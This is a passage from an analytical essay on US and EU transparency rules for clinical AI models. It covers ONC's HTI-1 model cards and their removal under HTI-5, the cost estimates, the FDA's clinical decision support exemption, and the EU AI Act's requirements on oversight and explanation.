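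HTI-1 therefore required documentation but no explanations of individual scores.

ONC's rule also didn't require developers to show clinicians the card. ONC had first proposed that users be able to see the information on the screen or through a link. It dropped this wording after commenters warned that too much information could make the software harder to use and discourage adoption, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access to "a limited set of identified users". A developer could therefore comply even if most of a hospital's doctors never saw a card.

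### Why the government dropped the cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the requirement as part of a larger deregulation known as HTI-5. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), cites President Trump's order to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy. It also gives four practical reasons:

- Developers reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of it.
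- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had found no public evidence that the cards led hospitals to remove a poor model or test one on their own patients.
- The duty was uneven, because companies that sold similar AI tools without certified record software did not have to supply cards.
- Developers said the work was burdensome and held back innovation.

The proposal's statement about the use of model cards reports a lack of evidence, not a measurement. Developers had started to deploy the cards less than a year earlier. ONC could have asked them how often users opened the cards, since software can record this. The proposal includes a usage count for another feature, which Epic's customers had used to reconcile 66 million medications with outside records, but it gives no similar count for model cards. It therefore doesn't show whether the cards went unread.

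The number of doctors who open a model card is also a poor measure of its value. A doctor treating a patient needs to know whether that patient's score is wrong, and a card can seldom help with that. It is better suited to the person who decides whether the hospital should use the model. If that person reads the card once and rejects a model that nobody has tested on similar patients, the card has been useful, even though almost nobody in the hospital has seen it. ONC knows of no case where this has happened, which weakens the argument for the cards more than the small number of doctors who read them.

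Developers have a fair complaint about uneven duties. If a hospital can buy a sepsis model from its record supplier or from another company, only the record supplier has to pay for a model card. Either extending the duty to all developers or abolishing it would remove the unfairness, but ONC says it lacks the legal authority to extend the duty on its own.

### The objections

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on HTI-5. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate requirements but asked ONC to keep the decision-support rules unchanged. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents doctors' practices, argued that without model cards, practices would have to assess suppliers' AI tools on their own and take on risks that should not be theirs.

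These groups represent the customers the cards were supposed to help, so their support is some evidence that hospitals value the information. The evidence is not strong, because developers prepare the cards, and a hospital may want to keep a document it rarely reads if someone else appears to be paying for it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered the government's reasons one by one in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). In 2022, his office had begun an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on suppliers' assurances that the tools were unbiased. They also said suppliers kept important information secret. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Such checks matter because the cost-based risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied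 disadvantaged Black patients even though it did not use race.

Bonta also points out that federal anti-discrimination rules require healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. Hospitals will still have this duty when suppliers no longer have to provide the cards. He argues that ONC should improve the cards if doctors find them hard to use.

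As evidence of demand, he cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an American group of hospitals and technology companies unrelated to the British hub CHAI. About 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important, and 36 health systems later used the coalition's model card. That later use is better evidence than the survey, because people can call transparency important without ever reading a card.

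Bonta's evidence shows a need more clearly than it shows that HTI-1 met it. The inquiry started more than two years before the cards appeared, so many of the hospitals' complaints may describe the situation the rule was meant to correct. In his letter, Bonta gives no case in which a hospital used a card to reject or repair a model. He also warns that HTI-5 would be a step backwards for "explainability", but the word, as he defines it, refers to documentation in which developers describe in plain language how their models should be used.

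ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification requirements, but the final rule, which appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026, removes only 14. It still drops the model cards. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to the oversight of AI in a later rule, though it is unclear whether that would include new transparency duties.

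The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reported warnings that HTI-5 would abolish the only federal transparency duty for AI inside certified record systems. Some other obligations remain, and the National Law Review advises developers to check their customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some tools, FDA requirements.

### What the cards cost

The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save more than $1.5 billion across all the rule's changes. The proposal gives a separate estimate of $6.8 million to $58.4 million a year for the model cards and the associated risk management.

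ONC started from the 2,200 to 4,600 hours that it thought a developer needed to build the required features. It assumed that maintaining them would take 12% of that time each year and that HTI-5 would remove 80% of the maintenance. It then added the time needed to keep the information up to date, and multiplied the total by 232 certified products and a labour cost of $139 an hour. The estimate breaks down as follows:

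| Work that developers no longer have to do | Hours per product each year | Annual cost for all products |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the features | 211 to 442 | $6.8 million to $14.3 million |
| Updating the model cards | 0 to 1,085 | $0 to $35.0 million |
| Managing risks and updating that information | 0 to 285 | $0 to $9.2 million |
| Total | 211 to 1,812 | $6.8 million to $58.4 million |

The total cost for each certified product is between about $29,000 and $252,000 a year. The range is wide mainly because developers supply different numbers of predictive tools, and a developer with none has no cards to update. The cost would barely affect a large company but might be significant for a small one. The figures are based on forecasts of working time, not records of what developers spent.

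ONC originally expected far larger benefits. When it adopted HTI-1, it predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. At the estimated rates, the cards and risk management would cost between $68 million and $584 million over the same period. They would pay for themselves by delivering about 2% to 20% of the $3 billion, even if they had no other benefit. The argument for dropping them therefore depends much more on the benefits being close to zero than on the costs being high.

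The benefits of requiring model cards could well be close to zero. The predicted benefits assumed that hospitals would read the cards, that the cards would be accurate and that hospitals could switch to a better model. Epic's first sepsis model came with a fact sheet that overstated how well it would perform in Michigan, so a supplier's document can mislead even a careful reader. A hospital that uses one company's record system may also find it hard to use another company's sepsis model, regardless of the information on the card.

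ONC estimates a saving of between 48,952 and 420,384 hours a year, but this leaves out the time hospitals will spend finding the same information themselves. If 5,000 hospitals each spent an extra 10 hours a year questioning suppliers, they would cancel out the low estimate. Cancelling out the high estimate would take about 84 hours each. A supplier can write one card for all its customers, so having every customer ask separately wastes time.

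Developers' savings from reduced certification requirements are unlikely to lower prices for hospitals. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's assumption that developers will invest the savings in new technology "rather than directly reduce costs on their end users". Patients could still benefit if the new technology is good.

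### An exemption for software that shows its basis

The FDA regulates medical devices, including many clinical models, but since 2016 American law has exempted some decision-support software. Congress wrote a four-part test into the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and software has to meet all four parts:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a device such as a heart monitor.
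2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software when she decides about a patient.

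Software that passes is not legally a device, so its maker can sell it without premarket review. A company that makes its software easier to check may therefore be able to release it sooner, contrary to the usual worry that transparency causes delay.

Many of the models that people most want explained cannot qualify for the exemption. Programs that read mammograms, chest X-rays or photographs of moles fail the first part of the test, even if they provide a heat map. The exemption also covers only software that advises professionals. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

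The January 2026 guidance lets somewhat more software avoid the device requirements. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the rest of the test. This is sensible, since a designer should not have to add poor treatments to a list to avoid regulation. But it makes the fourth part of the test more important, because a doctor who sees a single recommendation has no alternatives on the screen that might prompt them to reconsider it.

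The fourth part comes closer to requiring explanation than HTI-1 did, though much of what the FDA recommends for meeting it is documentation. The agency wants a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and any validation results. It also wants clinicians to see the patient facts relevant to the recommendation and to know if important data are missing. The FDA doesn't think clinicians can independently review a recommendation they must act on urgently, so it is hard for a sepsis alarm to qualify.

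A display permits independent review only if the clinician can use it to check the program's output herself. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the patient's kidney function and the guideline that sets the dose. The clinician can apply the guideline and reach the same answer without trusting the program. But if a neural network gives a 62% risk of readmission and lists age and past admissions as the main reasons, she can't work out whether 62% is right. She can only judge whether the reasons sound sensible, which they would for almost any score.

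The experiments with clinicians give little reason to think that showing a rationale is enough. Heat maps did not protect clinicians from Jabbour's biased model, and CORA's users gave up most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. CORA is a hard case for the legal standard because real passages from medical sources are close to what Congress seems to have had in mind. A company could meet the standard by showing such passages, even if they made doctors more likely to accept the software's errors. The standard depends on what the software is *intended* to let clinicians do, and companies don't have to test whether clinicians can actually do it.

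The exemption can also let companies substitute explanation for testing. Premarket review is far from perfect, and for many devices it does not involve a clinical trial, but companies must show evidence to an outside reviewer. Exempt software can reach patients without that outside review.

Requiring FDA review of all decision-support software would also do harm. Much of this software consists of reminders and guideline checks that a doctor can easily verify, and months of review would delay them for little benefit. The FDA could keep the exemption for these and ask for more evidence when a clinician cannot reproduce the recommendation from what is on the screen. For example, the company could test 100 clinicians on cases with planted errors and report how often they reject the errors (the resistance rate). This would take much less time than a trial that followed patients.

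### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more than medicine. The Act classes a clinical model as high-risk if the model is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an independent body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions.

Article 13 mainly requires documentation. The maker has to give hospitals instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. But it also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions have to describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

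The Act's wording leaves room for disagreement. A strict regulator could insist on an explanation for each patient, on the grounds that a hospital can't interpret a score without knowing what produced it, while a more relaxed one could accept a black-box model with clear instructions about what the score means and when it is unreliable. The Act doesn't require an interpretable model or name any explanation method, so the cost to developers will depend heavily on technical standards and on how regulators read the text.

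Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, those people should also remain aware of automation bias, but Ghassemi's research on advice from AI suggests that awareness alone may not protect them.

The Act gives patients only a limited right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people can get a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them. But this right applies to a separate list of uses, including emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, so a model isn't covered merely because it is a high-risk medical device. If a program misreads a patient's scan, the patient would therefore usually have to seek an explanation under other laws, such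 as data-protection law.

Under the Act as passed, the high-risk duties would begin to apply to medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The next month it proposed a larger change. The high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission could add similar requirements through device law. Device makers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules.

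Under any of these timetables, the duties are not yet in force for medical devices, but they may already have delayed some devices by making companies uncertain. A company designing a model now has to guess whether it will need an explanation for every patient, good instructions or something in between, and it may wait or sell in other markets first. Unclear wording and changing dates cause this uncertainty, and a clear documentation requirement would cause less of it.

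### What HTI-5 could reveal about delay

There is not yet good evidence that the transparency these laws require keeps useful tools from patients. ONC repeats developers' complaint that model cards held back innovation, but it doesn't name any tool they delayed. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model by August 2025, when the model card requirement had been in force for about eight months. The card didn't prevent the model's adoption, though it might have spread faster without one.

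Researchers can use the end of the duty to measure its effect. They could track how long tools take to get from release to routine use, and compare companies that have certified record software with companies that don't, which never had to supply cards under HTI-1. Comparing adoption before and after December 28, 2026 without this second group would be misleading, because models are improving quickly and hospitals would probably adopt more of them anyway.

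Suppose that certified developers' tools took an average of 10 months in 2026 and 7 months in 2028, while other companies' tools took 9 months and then 8. Certified developers became 3 months faster and the others 1 month faster. If both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, removing the requirement saved about 2 months:

$$(10-7)-(9-8)=2$$

That assumption may be wrong. HTI-5 also relieves certified developers of other duties at almost the same time, and any of these changes could free their staff to release tools sooner. Developers have known since December 2025 that the cards might go, so some may have stopped working on them early. Hospitals may require model cards in their contracts, in which case little would change. Researchers would have to record which tools still come with a card and compare them with those that no longer do.

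They would also need to track the tools after adoption. Saving two months helps if the tools work, but does harm if hospitals install more models that fail on their patients. Useful measures include how many hospitals test a model locally before using it, how far its accuracy falls short of the supplier's figures, and how long a hospital takes to switch off a model that performs poorly. Hospitals could collect the same information on models from both groups of companies.

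Some evidence from before the change may soon be hard to recover. Developers' logs could show how often anyone opened a card in 2025 and 2026, which would settle the question ONC left open. But companies have little reason to keep logs for a feature they no longer have to offer. HTI-5 also ends the requirement to submit plans for testing certified software in real use and narrows what developers must report from those tests, so hospitals or researchers would have to ask for the logs themselves.

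Even a careful study of HTI-5 would measure only the effect of documentation. A rule that required an explanation for every patient would create much more work for developers and clinicians, and could delay deployment much more. To measure that delay, a regulator would have to introduce such a rule for some tools before others, and none of these three laws does so.
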